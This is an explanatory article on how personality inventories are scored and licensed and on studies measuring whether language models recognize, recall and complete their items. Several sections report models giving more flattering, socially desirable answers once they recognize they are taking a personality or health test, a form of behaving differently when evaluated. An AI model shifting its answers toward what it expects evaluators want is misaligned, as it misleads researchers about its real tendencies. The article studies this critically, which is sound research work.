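# Evidence that language models recognize and reproduce personality inventory items

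## How personality inventories are written, scored and published

A personality inventory is a published questionnaire whose answers add up to scores on traits such as extraversion. Psychologists wrote these questionnaires for people, but in recent years researchers have also given them to large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to describe the models' apparent personalities. Many inventories are on the web with their scoring instructions, and developers train language models largely on text from the web. A model may therefore have been trained on a test and its scoring instructions before a researcher gives it the test. Researchers can check by experiment whether, and in what sense, models have learned these tests.

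### Items, traits and scoring keys

A personality inventory consists of short statements, called items, and a scale for rating them. The International Personality Item Pool (IPIP) is a free collection of items that the psychologist Lewis Goldberg began in the 1990s. Its 50-item sample questionnaire contains statements such as "Am the life of the party" and "Am always prepared". Respondents rate how accurately each statement describes them as they generally are now, from 1 (very inaccurate) to 5 (very accurate).

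The fifty items measure the Big Five, the broad traits that psychologists arrived at through factor analysis, a statistical method for finding which ratings tend to rise and fall together. Sanjay Srivastava's guide to measuring them, at the University of Oregon, describes each by the narrower traits it takes in:

- Extraversion: talkative, energetic, assertive.
- Agreeableness: sympathetic, kind, affectionate.
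- Conscientiousness: organized, thorough, planful.
- Neuroticism: tense, moody, anxious. Some inventories score the opposite pole and call it Emotional Stability.
- Openness to Experience: imaginative, insightful, with wide interests. Some inventories call it Intellect or Imagination.

The scoring key is a table showing which trait each item counts toward and in which direction. Agreeing with "Am the life of the party" raises the Extraversion score, while agreeing with "Don't talk a lot" lowers it, which makes the second item reverse-keyed. Under IPIP's scoring rule, an ordinary item adds the number the respondent chose, and a reverse-keyed item adds 6 minus that number, so "very inaccurate" scores 5 and "very accurate" scores 1.

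If someone rates "Am the life of the party" 4 and "Don't talk a lot" 2, the first item contributes 4 and the second, which is reverse-scored, contributes 6 − 2 = 4. The total is 8, on a range from 2 to 10. A scorer who forgot to reverse the second answer would get 4 + 2 = 6, the midpoint, for a person who has twice described themselves as outgoing. Someone who strongly agrees with both items scores 5 + (6 − 5) = 6, so the blanket agreement cancels out. The same method works for other scales that start at 1. With six response options, the reversed score is 7 minus the response.

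The usual argument for including reverse-keyed items is this cancelling, since some people may tend to agree with any statement. Johnson (2014), however, in *Measuring thirty facets of the Five Factor Model*, called such response biases hypothetical and preferred scales whose items correlate well with one another over scales with equal numbers of forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items. IPIP gives a different reason for mixing the two: respondents who see several similar items in a row may notice what the items measure and give them all the same answer.

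An item's scoring direction also depends on which end of the trait the inventory names and scores, so it can't be determined from the item's wording alone. "Get stressed out easily" is reverse-keyed in the 50-item questionnaire, where the fourth scale is Emotional Stability. In Johnson's 120-item inventory, the same item is scored positively, toward Neuroticism.

### How authors choose the items

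Johnson distinguishes three ways of building a scale. An external strategy keeps items whose answers correlate with an outside fact about the respondents, such as whether acquaintances name them as the most extraverted. An internal strategy keeps items whose answers correlate with one another. An intuitive strategy keeps items that the author judges to suit the trait.

Goldberg used all of them to build free substitutes for the NEO PI-R, a commercial Big Five inventory that divides each trait into six narrower facets. Goldberg correlated people's answers to the 1,252 items then in the pool with their scores on the NEO PI-R's 30 facets. For each facet, Goldberg first chose the five items with the highest positive correlations and the five with the highest negative ones, but relaxed the even split where one direction worked much better. Goldberg then replaced near-duplicates, items that strayed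 from the facet's main theme, and items that made the scale less consistent. The finished scales correlated on average .73 with the originals, or .94 after a correction for the unreliability of both.

Johnson used the answers of 21,588 people who had taken the 300-item inventory online to cut it to 120 items, four per facet, and tried to keep their content close to that of the NEO PI-R. The journal article prints the chosen items with their scoring keys. A substitute like this measures nearly the same thing as the commercial scale in different words, so a model that can recite it has not shown that it remembers the NEO PI-R.

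How an item was constructed also affects how easily a reader can tell what it measures. Most people could guess the trait behind "I am a sociable person". An item may give no such clue if an author picked it because two groups happened to answer it differently, or if it rests on a specialist theory. Johnson's example of an item based on theory is "I like the Washington monument better than the Jefferson memorial", which a Freudian might count toward phallic character.

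### Seven inventories and their owners

The University of Oregon guide explains that United States copyright covers every written work from the moment it is created. Other people may reprint an inventory if the owner allows it or has placed it in the public domain, or if the copying counts as fair use, a doctrine the guide calls "pretty fuzzy".

The IPIP has the least restrictive terms of use. Its website holds over 3,000 items and over 250 scales, all in the public domain, and IPIP's *Obtaining Permission* lets anyone use them for any purpose, commercial or not. Users may reword, reorder and translate the items, and many have. *The international personality item pool and the future of public-domain personality measures* (2006) reports that over 80 publications had already used IPIP scales and that items had been translated into more than 25 languages.

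The Big Five Inventory, or BFI-44, has 44 short phrases. The psychologist Oliver John holds the copyright and lets researchers use it without charge for noncommercial work. John's laboratory offers the inventory online, where the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Big Five Inventory (BFI)* also gives the scoring key by item number. The Extraversion scale, for example, consists of items 1, 6, 11, 16, 21, 26, 31 and 36, with the reverse-scored ones in bold. A handbook chapter reprints the whole inventory with its scoring instructions.

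Paul Costa and Robert McCrae's NEO PI-R, which has 240 items, is published commercially by the testing company PAR. According to its *Permissions & Licensing*, PAR requires written permission to print even a few sample items, charges a fee for that permission, and prohibits printing an entire test or scale in any publication, including dissertations.

The MMPI-2 is a clinical test, the 1989 revision of an instrument that first appeared in 1943 to help with psychiatric diagnosis. Respondents mark its 567 items true or false, so the key gives the answer that counts toward each scale and the 6-minus rule does not apply. The original clinical scales came from an external strategy, which compared the answers of patients with those of visitors to the University of Minnesota's hospitals. The University of Minnesota Press's *Introduction to MMPI-2* (2015) states that the university's Regents own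 the copyright and that only suitably qualified clinicians should interpret the results. The newer *MMPI-3 User's Guide for the Score and Clinical Interpretive Reports* (Ben-Porath and Tellegen, 2020) includes a notice forbidding any copying of the guide without the press's written permission.

Three more questionnaires appear in tests of language models, two of which do not measure personality in the narrow sense. The 40-item Portrait Values Questionnaire (PVQ-40), by Shalom Schwartz, measures human values. The Moral Foundations Questionnaire (MFQ) measures how much weight people give to considerations such as harm and fairness. The Short Dark Triad (SD-3), by Daniel Jones and Delroy Paulhus, measures narcissism, Machiavellianism and psychopathy. In *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs*, Han, Song and colleagues (2025) tested models on all three and the BFI-44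 because studies of language models often use them.

All three have academic authors and are under copyright by default unless those authors have released them, though according to the University of Oregon guide, a small academic study can probably use a noncommercial measure without formal permission. The MFQ is easy to find in full. *Moral Foundations Questionnaire* (Graham, Haidt and Nosek, 2008), a version that people can score themselves, is on a college website. The page includes the questions, the scoring instructions, the average scores of politically moderate Americans and a description of how liberals and conservatives usually differ from them. Ownership terms can affect what a model learns only by affecting how much of this text circulates, which may differ a good deal from what the owner permits.

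### Recall, recognition and inference from wording

A model can "know" an inventory in several senses. Item 6 of the IPIP's 50-item questionnaire, "Don't talk a lot", can illustrate them.

Recall means producing an item's wording or key from memory, without seeing it. For example, a model has recalled an item if it is given only the name of the questionnaire and the number 6, and replies "Don't talk a lot". Recognition means identifying an item on sight as part of a personality test, or of one named inventory, as when a model is shown "Don't talk a lot" and replies that it comes from a Big Five questionnaire. Inference from wording means using an item's meaning to work out which trait it measures or in which direction it is scored. A model shown the same item could infer that agreement should lower the Extraversion score, because quiet people are less extraverted.

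Inference needs no earlier exposure to the item. A person with only the five lines of adjectives above could probably assign most of the fifty IPIP items correctly, so a model that does so has not shown that it remembers them. Recognition is also possible without earlier exposure, because IPIP items have a distinctive style. They drop the word "I" and start with a verb, as in "Have a soft heart" and "Like order". Someone who knew the style could associate an invented line such as "Am fond of long dinners" with the IPIP. Naming the exact inventory is harder, and sometimes there is no single right answer, since "Talk to a lot of different people at parties" is item 31 of the 50-item questionnaire and item 37 of the 120-item one.

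Such duplicates also complicate recall. IPIP notes that the scales it built to represent existing inventories have no specified item order. A model that fails to produce "item 31" may have learned the sentence but not its number, so the failure does not show that the sentence was missing from its training data. Han and colleagues point out that a model can also repeat an item word for word without understanding what it measures or how to score it.

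A model's memory of a scoring key would show most clearly on items whose plain meaning suggests the wrong answer, or no answer. One pair of items from the two IPIP questionnaires comes close to this. "Don't like to draw attention to myself" counts toward Extraversion, in reverse, in the 50-item version, while "Am afraid to draw attention to myself" counts toward Neuroticism in the 120-item version. A sensible reader might well put both under one trait. But the word "afraid" is a hint, so a model could sort the pair correctly just by reading carefully.

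### Contamination in a test with no right answers

Contamination is the presence of test material in a model's training data, which may affect its test results. A model that has seen the answers to a mathematics exam can score well without being able to solve the problems. A personality inventory has no correct answers to leak. For human respondents, the University of Oregon guide describes practice effects as a real concern for IQ tests but prior exposure as "almost certainly less of a problem" for self-report personality inventories. Someone who has taken a Big Five questionnaire before can still answer the next one honestly.

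An inventory's scoring key shows which answers lead to a particular score. IPIP's *History of the International Personality Item Pool* records an early concern among psychologists, well before language models existed, that job applicants would use the free IPIP keys to cheat on commercial inventories. A model could likewise choose its answers to fit a profile, either because a user has asked for one or because its training favours replies that sound agreeable and calm. Neither the applicant nor the model strictly needs the key, since both can guess what an employer hopes to hear about "Shirk my duties". Evidence that a model can steer its score therefore does not by itself establish contamination.

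Psychologists have also published a great deal about how various groups of people score. The MFQ form, for example, prints average scores. A model that has learned from this literature might reproduce the profile it describes. Its scores would then look orderly and human, and a researcher could easily mistake them for a stable disposition of the model's own.

According to Han and colleagues, Miotto and colleagues warned in a 2022 study of GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, that models may reproduce the personality or value profiles the scientific literature would predict for them, and so reveal little about their own tendencies. Hagendorff and colleagues wrote in 2024 that test results might reflect exposure during training more than a model's real characteristics, and several papers in 2025 warned that the training data could have included the items or the scoring procedures. These suspicions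 were reasonable given how much of the material is online, but Han and colleagues found no earlier work that had systematically measured how familiar models were with particular inventories.

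## Telling a personality survey from a handful of items

Han and colleagues set out to measure how well models knew particular inventories. A year earlier, Salecha, Ireland and colleagues (2024) had measured a narrower ability, recognizing from a few items that they come from a personality test. *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses* mainly studied social desirability bias, the tendency of survey respondents to give answers that make them look good. The researchers found that models gave more flattering answers when several items appeared together. They attributed this to the models recognizing that they were filling in a personality survey, so they also tested whether models could do that. It seems to be the earliest recognition test of this kind with published numbers.

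### One item at a time, or twenty

The questionnaire was a 100-item IPIP form that Goldberg built as a substitute for the five broad scales of the NEO PI-R, with twenty items per trait and the usual five-point rating scale. Salecha and colleagues gave it to the models in batches, varying the size from one item to twenty. Each batch went into a new session, so a model could not see items from earlier batches. The instructions were close to those that people get, with an added request to reply with exactly as many numbers as there were items. The researchers averaged the results over 30 runs per model.

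The experiment compared separate prompts of different lengths, and a model received every item in a batch before it gave its first rating. *Large Language Models Just Want To Be Liked* (2025), an interview with two of the researchers on the website of Stanford's institute for human-centered AI, can obscure this by describing a model that answers a handful of questions and then realizes what it is taking. The experiment did not follow a model through one questionnaire to see where its answers changed.

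The eight models were OpenAI's text-davinci-002, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4; Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku and Claude 3 Opus; Google's PaLM 2; and Meta's Llama 2 and Llama 3. Newer models have long since replaced them all. The article dates every run to between August and December 2023. That can't be right for Claude 3, because the version names it lists for both Claude models include the date 29 February 2024.

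### What the models identified

For the recognition test, the researchers showed models items drawn at random from the questionnaire. With five items, GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3 identified a personality survey more than 90% of the time, compared with 55% for PaLM 2 and 45% for GPT-3.5.

A model can recognize a personality survey from the mix of topics in as few as five items, without remembering the items themselves. Five items drawn at random from a survey with twenty items for each of five traits cover between three and four traits on average. In IPIP's 50-item questionnaire, for example, "Get stressed out easily" could come from a health form if it appeared alone, but when it appears with "Am always prepared" and "Have a soft heart", few sources other than a personality test come to mind.

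The meaning of the 45% score depends on what counted as a correct answer. The article describes the task as identifying the source of the questions as a personality survey. By that description, a model did not have to mention the Big Five, IPIP or this 100-item form. But the article includes neither the question nor the marking rule, and leaves the full methods to a supplement. If the question was open, such as "Where do these items come from?", then 45% is a respectable score. If it was a yes-or-no question about whether the items came from a personality survey, 45% is close to the 50% expected from guessing.

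The article also reports no comparison set, such as items from a political poll or a job satisfaction form, so its percentages are hit rates without a false-alarm rate. A model that answered "personality survey" to any list of short statements about oneself would have scored 100%. Even so, GPT-4's result is easy to believe, given how plain the items are.

In interviews for PsyPost's *Scientists shocked to find AI's social desirability bias exceeds typical human standards*, two of the researchers make the more specific claim that models give flattering answers because they recognize a Big Five test. That would require a model to tell a Big Five questionnaire from, say, the Short Dark Triad, and the article describes no experiment that checked this. The article's recognition rates also come from asking models directly, so they don't show how often a model would name the test unprompted while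 filling it in.

### How far the answers moved

GPT-4's average scores moved toward the flattering end on all five traits when the batch grew from one item to twenty.

| Trait | One item per session | Twenty items per session | Change in human standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 3.31 | 4.09 | +1.40 |
| Conscientiousness | 3.25 | 4.20 | +1.42 |
| Extraversion | 3.00 | 3.74 | +0.89 |
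| Agreeableness | 3.64 | 4.41 | +1.20 |
| Neuroticism | 2.87 | 2.02 | −1.11 |

The last column gives the changes in standard deviations, a measure of how much people differ from one another on a trait. Ignoring the signs, the average change is 1.20 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, that would move an average person to about the 88th percentile. Johannes Eichstaedt, one of the researchers, called it "an insane effect size" in the Stanford HAI interview. Aadesh Salecha's example in the same interview, of an average person landing in the 90th percentile for extraversion after five questions, is a little high. Extraversion changed least of the five traits, and even with twenty items its change of 0.89 standard deviations corresponds to roughly the 81st percentile.

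All eight models shifted in the desirable direction, but by very different amounts. Here is each model's average shift between one item and ten, along with its recognition rate where the article gives one.

| Model | Identified a personality survey from five items | Shift from one item to ten, in human standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | over 90% | 1.06 |
| Llama 3 | over 90% | 0.98 |
| Claude 3 Opus | over 90% (one figure for "Claude 3") | 0.62 |
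| GPT-3.5 | 45% | 0.48 |
| text-davinci-002 | – | 0.37 |
| PaLM 2 | 55% | 0.36 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | over 90% (one figure for "Claude 3") | 0.29 |
| Llama 2 | – | 0.18 |

### Whether recognition causes the shift

Salecha and colleagues observe that models better at identifying the survey seem to show larger biases. This is roughly true, but the comparison includes very few models, and GPT-3.5 shifted more than PaLM 2 despite recognizing the survey less often. If the single figure for Claude 3 covers Haiku, then Haiku nearly always recognized the survey but shifted less than both of the models that often failed to.

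Even a perfect ordering would not settle the question, because newer and larger models differ from older ones in many ways. Better reading comprehension would raise recognition, and heavier training on people's ratings of their replies could separately make the models' answers more agreeable and calm. Eichstaedt suspects that this training is part of the cause, while Salecha thinks the effect is hard to attribute to any one phase of training.

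A better test uses the same model and changes only what it is told. The researchers told GPT-4 in the prompt that it was completing a Big Five personality survey. Its answers then shifted toward the desirable end even when the prompt held a single item, and the shift was about as large as when five items were shown together without that statement. This result is the main evidence that recognition causes the shift. It also shows that the shift does not require a long prompt.

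However, the announcement named the Big Five, which is more than the recognition test had asked for. A model that has read about the Big Five might then produce the profile it associates with people who take such tests. The article also reports no neutral announcement for comparison, so being told that it was filling in any survey might have been enough to make GPT-4's answers more flattering.

Simple recognition also cannot explain the full curve. GPT-4 already identified the survey over 90% of the time from five items, yet its shift from the single-item scores still grew from 1.06 standard deviations at ten items to 1.20 at twenty. Its answers may depend on its degree of certainty, which a right-or-wrong identification doesn't measure, or the extra items may affect its answers in some other way.

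### Paraphrased and reversed items

Salecha told Stanford HAI that the team paraphrased the items in case models were recognizing exact phrases from their training data. The paraphrases, written by hand, kept the meaning, and GPT-4's shift stayed about the same size. The shift also persisted across three item orders (IPIP's own sequence, shuffled within each trait, and shuffled completely) and a range of temperatures, the setting that controls how random a model's output is. The models therefore seem to react to the kind of test, even when they can't rely on memorized wording.

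That conclusion has limits. A model that had learned "Am the life of the party" might treat "Liven up every gathering I go to" as the same item, since a good paraphrase keeps the meaning. The article reports the size of the shift for paraphrased items but no recognition rate. The result also doesn't show whether the models had memorized the original items, because a model that had memorized them could still react the same way to anything that resembles a personality test.

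Training data may also matter more generally, since a model that had never been trained on a personality test would presumably have trouble identifying one. Salecha and colleagues expect the same shift on other measures as popular as the Big Five, but think it may not appear on measures that are rarer in the training data or that give respondents less opportunity to look good.

One kind of rewording, reverse-keying, did make a difference. To rule out acquiescence, the habit of agreeing with whatever a question states, the researchers made one version of the questionnaire with every item reverse-keyed, using negations, and another with every item positively keyed. If longer batches simply made GPT-4 agree more, its scores on traits such as extraversion should have fallen on the all-reversed version. Its scores still moved toward the desirable end, by 0.54 standard deviations, compared with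 1.22 on the standard questionnaire and 1.15 on the all-positive one.

It is unclear why reversal cut the shift by more than half. Acquiescence could explain the drop, but it should also have made the shift larger on the all-positive version than on the standard questionnaire, and the shift was slightly smaller. Salecha and colleagues point out that reverse-keyed items tend to group separately from positive ones in human data, and suggest that the two also differ in meaning. GPT-4 may also have handled negated sentences less reliably, or been less likely to recognize a page of them as a personality test. A recognition test on the reversed items could have checked this last possibility, but the article reports none.

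### Later models and medical questionnaires

O'Malley (2026), in *Social Desirability Bias in Health Screening Questionnaire Responses Generated by OpenAI Models*, repeated the comparison between single items and groups of items on four somewhat newer models: GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, o1-mini and o1. The tests, run in April 2025, used four medical questionnaires, on anxiety, depression, drinking and general lifestyle. Each model answered each questionnaire as "a random member of the public", 100 times with one item per session and 100 times with all the items together. In 14 of the 16 pairings of model and questionnaire, the model gave significantly healthier answers when it saw the whole questionnaire. On the PHQ-9, a depression scale that runs from 0 to 27, GPT-4o mini's average fell from 17.5 with single items to 5.6 with the whole questionnaire.

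O'Malley describes the whole-questionnaire condition as the one in which the test was recognizable, but did not ask the models to identify it. The study therefore extends the shift to new models and new tests, but only assumes that the models recognized those tests. O'Malley acknowledges this and offers two other explanations. A long run of clinical items might lead a model to answer in a more formal, clinical style, or a mixture of items with different emotional tones might balance out and move the answers toward the middle of the scale. O'Malley argues from the announcement experiment that neither is likely to explain the whole shift, though that experiment used a different model and a personality questionnaire.

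The single-item answers are also somewhat suspect. Answering one item at a time as a random member of the public, O'Malley's models scored between 13.5 and 17.5 on the PHQ-9, while the general-population average is about 3. When given the whole questionnaire, they scored between 5.6 and 11.2, which is still too high but closer to real people. The single-item answers therefore don't look like a sound baseline, which they would have to be for the drop to count as a bias.

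The same worry applies to GPT-4. Its single-item averages in the 2024 study all lie between 2.87 and 3.64, close to the scale's midpoint of 3. A model that answered 3 to most lone items would produce averages like these. So would a model that agreed with nearly everything, since the ordinary and reverse-keyed items would cancel out. Some of the 1.2 standard deviations could then reflect GPT-4 starting to answer coherently once it had some context, which the announcement might have supplied just as well as the extra items did. O'Malley considers default middle answers as a partial explanation for the anxiety and depression results, but notes that they can't explain the results on the AUDIT, a drinking questionnaire scored from 0 to 40. When given one item at a time, the two GPT-4o models averaged only 2.5 and 3.0 on it, and the two o1 models 11.7 and 13.1, all well below the midpoint of 20.

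The AUDIT also produced both exceptions to the general pattern. GPT-4o's average score barely changed when it saw the whole questionnaire, while GPT-4o mini reported more drinking, with its average rising from 2.5 to 5.2. If GPT-4o mini did recognize the test, that did not make its answers more flattering.

As a remedy, O'Malley proposes keeping the prompt the same length and varying only whether its purpose is apparent, for example by hiding the items among neutral filler. Researchers could also include the recognition question and compare a single model's answers when it identified the test with its answers when it did not.

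*Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs* (2026) found large desirability effects on rating-scale questionnaires in nine models, but it instructed the models either to answer honestly or to make a good impression, so it did not test whether they recognized the questionnaires. *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (2025) tested whether models recognized the trait or value behind an item, not the kind of test it came from. The five-item identification rates therefore still come from models more than two years old. Newer models would very likely do at least as well, since GPT-4 was already above 90% and the task is easy for a careful reader.

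## Reproducing items by number and filling in missing words

Producing item 31 of the Big Five Inventory on request is much harder than recognizing a personality survey, because the item's wording can hardly be guessed from the inventory's name and a number. Han and colleagues, four researchers at Seoul National University, tested models on requests like this in the first part of their study. They also tested whether models know how items are scored. They posted the study in October 2025, revised it in January 2026, and published it in March 2026 in the Findings of EACL, a computational linguistics conference. The January revision replaced their main measure of whether a model had reproduced an item.

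### The two requests

The researchers tested 21 models on the BFI-44, PVQ-40, MFQ and SD-3, all in English. Eight models were from OpenAI (versions of GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5), three were Gemini models from Google, two were from Anthropic (Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude Sonnet 4.5), two were Llama 3.1 models from Meta, and six were Chinese models from the Qwen3 and GLM families.

In the first test, the prompt contains an inventory's name, an item number, and a request for the item's exact wording. The instructions are to output only the item and to keep the original wording and punctuation "if you know it". They don't offer "I don't know" as an answer, so a model that has no memory of the item has to invent something or disobey them.

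The second test hides the most informative word in an item and asks the model to supply it. For example, in "I see myself as someone who is reserved", from the ten-item short form of the Big Five Inventory (BFI-10), the hidden word is "reserved". A psychology expert chose the words to hide. The prompt describes the text as a psychometric item but doesn't name the inventory. Only the exact word counts, so "quiet" would be wrong. The score is the share of an inventory's items that the model completes correctly.

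Asking a model to reproduce an item by its number is a strict test of recall, because the prompt contains none of the item's text. When a model fills in a missing word, it may be recalling the item or inferring the word from the rest of the sentence.

In version 1 of the study, the researchers sent each request to each model once, at temperature 0, which makes the output as predictable as possible. In version 2, they raised the temperature to 0.7 and repeated each request three times so they could report margins of error.

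### Edit distance, and why refusals spoiled it

In version 1, the researchers scored the first test by edit distance, the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one text into another. Turning "Tends to be lazy" into "Tends to be quiet" takes five edits: four substitutions and one insertion. For an inventory of N items with an average length of L characters, the score is

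(edits for item 1 + edits for item 2 + … + edits for item N) ÷ (N × L).

A model would score 0 if it reproduced every item perfectly and 1 if it returned nothing, since recovering the items would then take one insertion per character.

The average score across all models and inventories was 1.92, almost twice as bad as the score of 1 for an empty reply. Han and colleagues attributed this to models paraphrasing the items or refusing to reproduce them because of copyright. Refusals raise the average the most because they are usually much longer than a personality item. Correcting a refusal ten times as long as the item takes edits totaling at least nine times the item's length. Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 8.51 and Llama 3.1 405B averaged 6.94. Excluding the two Claude and two Llama models lowers the overall average to 1.07. The median for all 21 models was 0.90, slightly better than an empty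 reply.

The measure can also mislead when models do answer. The BFI-44 includes both "Tends to be quiet" (item 21) and "Tends to be lazy" (item 23). BFI items average about 26 characters, so a model that mixed up these two would score about 0.2 on each, better than any model's actual average on the inventory. A fair paraphrase of item 21, such as "Doesn't say much", would score far worse than the wrong item.

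Version 2 showed that GPT-5 had memorized nearly all of the BFI-44 items, even though its edit distance of 0.83, slightly worse than GPT-4o's 0.77, suggests that neither model had. GPT-5 also refused about one request in seven. If a typical refusal was six times as long as the item, the refusals alone would add about 0.7 to its edit distance.

### Embedding similarity and a baseline

For version 2, the researchers removed the refusals and compared the remaining answers with the real items by embedding similarity. An embedding model converts a text into a vector, a long list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. The usual measure of similarity between two vectors a and b is the cosine of the angle between them, a·b ÷ (|a||b|), which is 1 when they point in the same direction and close to 0 when they have little in common. A paraphrase can score well on this measure,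 and the length of an answer matters much less.

The average similarity was 0.31. As a baseline, the researchers measured how similar the items are to plain definitions of the traits being tested, and the average was 0.32. A definition of extraversion doesn't reproduce any item, so a model can score about 0.3 just by writing on the right topic, and the overall average gives no evidence that the models recalled anything. The averages for the BFI-44 and SD-3 are slightly above their baselines, and those for the other two inventories are below.

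In the BFI-44, the trait an item measures can usually be predicted from its number. According to the scoring key in a copy on Michigan Technological University's website, the first forty items repeat the order Extraversion, Agreeableness, Conscientiousness, Neuroticism, Openness. A model that had learned only this pattern could invent a suitable sentence for any of those numbers. It might answer a request for item 36 with "Enjoys being around people", when the real item is "Is outgoing, sociable".

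### GPT-5 and the Big Five Inventory

GPT-5's answers on the BFI-44 were much better than this kind of guessing could produce. Their average similarity to the real items was 0.67, about twice the baseline. The researchers also had a language model rate, on a six-point scale, how closely each answer matched the item, and GPT-5 averaged 5.74. In the second test, GPT-5 correctly filled in 84% of the hidden words.

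The judge's rating is the most convincing of these figures. GPT-5 received 132 requests (44 items in each of three runs), refused 19 and answered the other 113. Those answers averaged 5.74, so at most about five can have received the lowest rating, even if all the others were perfect. GPT-5 must therefore have learned the wording of most of the items and their order. It can also reason before it answers, so it may reach item 31 by going through the list from the start, though the study doesn't test this.

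The table shows results for some of the models on the BFI-44. The refusal rates and judge's ratings come from version 2, and the ratings cover only the requests that a model answered. The hidden-word results come from version 1, where GPT-5 found 82% of the hidden words.

| Model | Refused to reproduce the item | Judge's rating of the answers (out of 6) | Hidden words found |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 14% | 5.74 | 82% |
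| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 71% | 4.63 | 66% |
| GLM-4.5 | 0% | 3.32 | 39% |
| GPT-5 mini | 2% | 3.07 | 57% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0% | 1.92 | 43% |
| GPT-5 nano | 62% | 1.90 | 20% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0% | 1.89 | 45% |
| GPT-4o | 13% | 1.77 | 34% |
| Qwen3 235B | 0% | 1.69 | 23% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0% | 1.64 | 52% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 98% | 1.50 | 77% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 98% | 1.00 | 34% |

Only four of the 21 models have a rating above 3, and GPT-5 is well ahead of the other three. GLM-4.5 never refused and averaged 3.32. It could have reproduced a little under half of the items and missed the rest completely, or most of its answers could have been roughly half right. Its edit distance on the BFI-44 was 0.44, one of the lowest in the study, so it clearly reproduced some of the text.

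GPT-4o answered most of the requests, but its answers rarely resembled the items. In an illustration at the start of the study, however, it identified a BFI-10 item as part of the Big Five Inventory and assigned it to Extraversion. This is only one example, but it is consistent with GPT-4o being better at recognizing items it is shown than at recalling them from their numbers.

GPT-5's similarity of 0.67 looks low if its answers were almost perfect, but the BFI's opening phrase may explain the gap. The Michigan Technological University copy prints "I see Myself as Someone Who..." once, above the list, followed by items such as "Is talkative". *R.U.Psycho?* (2025), a paper on giving psychological tests to language models, includes the phrase in every item, as in "I see myself as someone who is talkative". Both versions are online. A model that returns one when the researchers expected the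 other has still recalled the item, but its embedding similarity will be lower because most of the longer sentence has no counterpart in the shorter one.

Edit distance is even more sensitive to this. The phrase takes up 28 characters, more than the average item without it. If the reference text lacks the phrase, a model that includes it scores worse than 1 even if the rest of the item is exact. The phrase can also inflate similarity, since any two BFI items look more alike when both begin with the same six words. A judge that understands the task can ignore the phrase, which is a good reason to prefer the ratings on this inventory. The simplest fix would be to remove the phrase from both texts before comparing them.

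### What the refusals leave behind

Removing refusals was clearly better than counting them as very bad answers, but some of the averages are now based on very few replies. The most extreme case is Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the MFQ. It refused 96.9% of the requests, which leaves three answers from 32 items and three runs. Those answers had the best results in the study, with a similarity of 0.95 and a perfect rating of 6. The margins of error are zero on both measures, so the three answers were probably the same item reproduced in the same way each time. This suggests that Claude knew one MFQ item, but it doesn't show whether Claude knew the other 31.

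This result has little effect on the study's averages, which seem to give more weight to models that answered more often. The reported average similarity for the MFQ is 0.17, while a plain average of the 21 models would be 0.20. But a reader comparing individual models could easily conclude that Claude had memorized the MFQ and that GPT-5, at 0.31, had not. GPT-4o's similarity on the same inventory, 0.37, is based on a single answer, since it refused the other 95 requests.

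Refusal rates also varied widely between inventories, even for the same model. Here are the figures for three models with large differences and for GLM-4.5, which rarely refused.

| Model | BFI-44 | MFQ | PVQ-40 | SD-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 14% | 41% | 16% | 69% |
| GPT-4o | 13% | 99% | 43% | 36% |
| GLM-4.5 | 0% | 6% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 71% | 97% | 0% | 99% |

A refusal doesn't show whether a model knows an item, because a model may decline any request that looks like a copyright problem, whether or not it learned the text. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused all but two of 132 requests on the BFI-44, yet it correctly filled in 77% of the hidden words, second only to GPT-5. The hidden-word prompt doesn't ask for a whole item or name a test, so it gives a model less reason to refuse.

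Claude Sonnet 4.5 never refused on the PVQ-40, so its results there are complete, but they are poor, with a similarity of 0.45 against a baseline of 0.41 and a rating of 1.98. On the BFI-44, its rating of 4.63 comes from the 38 requests it answered, with a margin of error of 0.65. Those answers are good enough to show that it remembered some items, but they don't establish what share of the inventory it knew, because it may have answered mainly the requests for items it was sure of.

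### Knowing an item but not its number

When a model answers the first test incorrectly, it may still have learned the item without its number. Researchers often shuffle items, quote a few in articles, or list them by trait, and a model that learned an inventory from such sources would reproduce real items under the wrong numbers. The MFQ has two parts, so a copy that restarted the numbering in the second part would give a model two different items numbered 5.

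GPT-5's results on the other inventories may involve this problem. It found 88% of the hidden words on the PVQ-40 and 81% on the MFQ, about the same share as on the BFI-44, but its ratings for reproducing items by number were only 2.77 and 2.12. Perhaps it had memorized the items but not their numbers, or perhaps it hadn't memorized them and the hidden words were easy to guess. The two tests can't separate these explanations, because a low rating for reproducing an item by number doesn't show whether the model invented a sentence or gave a real item from elsewhere in the inventory.

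A model that answers "item 12" with the exact wording of item 17 has recalled something, but the current scoring treats it like a model that made up a sentence. Researchers could find such cases in the existing answers by comparing each answer with every item in the inventory and recording whether it matches any item, as well as whether it matches the right one.

Researchers could also show a model one item and ask for the next, which would test recall of the items' order without relying on their numbers. Or they could ask for the complete list and count the real items in it, regardless of order.

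Success in the first test is much easier to interpret. GPT-5 might guess from the rotation of traits that item 15 is about Openness, but it could hardly guess the wording "Is ingenious, a deep thinker". The test can therefore give convincing evidence that a model has memorized an inventory, but it can't rule out memorization when a model fails.

### How many hidden words can a reader guess?

Scores on the missing-word test don't depend on item numbers, but a model can guess some of the words without having seen the inventory. Most people would guess "calm" in "Remains calm in tense situations", and "not easily upset" practically defines "stable" in "Is emotionally stable, not easily upset". The word "ingenious" in "Is ingenious, a deep thinker" is harder to guess because "thoughtful", "wise" and "intelligent" would also fit, so a model that answers "ingenious" has probably seen the item.

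The weaker models' scores give a rough idea of how often guessing succeeds. On the BFI-44, eight of the 21 models scored between 16% and 21% in version 1, and none scored below 16%. Some of these models may remember an item or two, so the rate for pure guessing could be lower, though a better guesser would presumably score higher than they did. The median was 28%, and GPT-5 scored 82%, about three times that.

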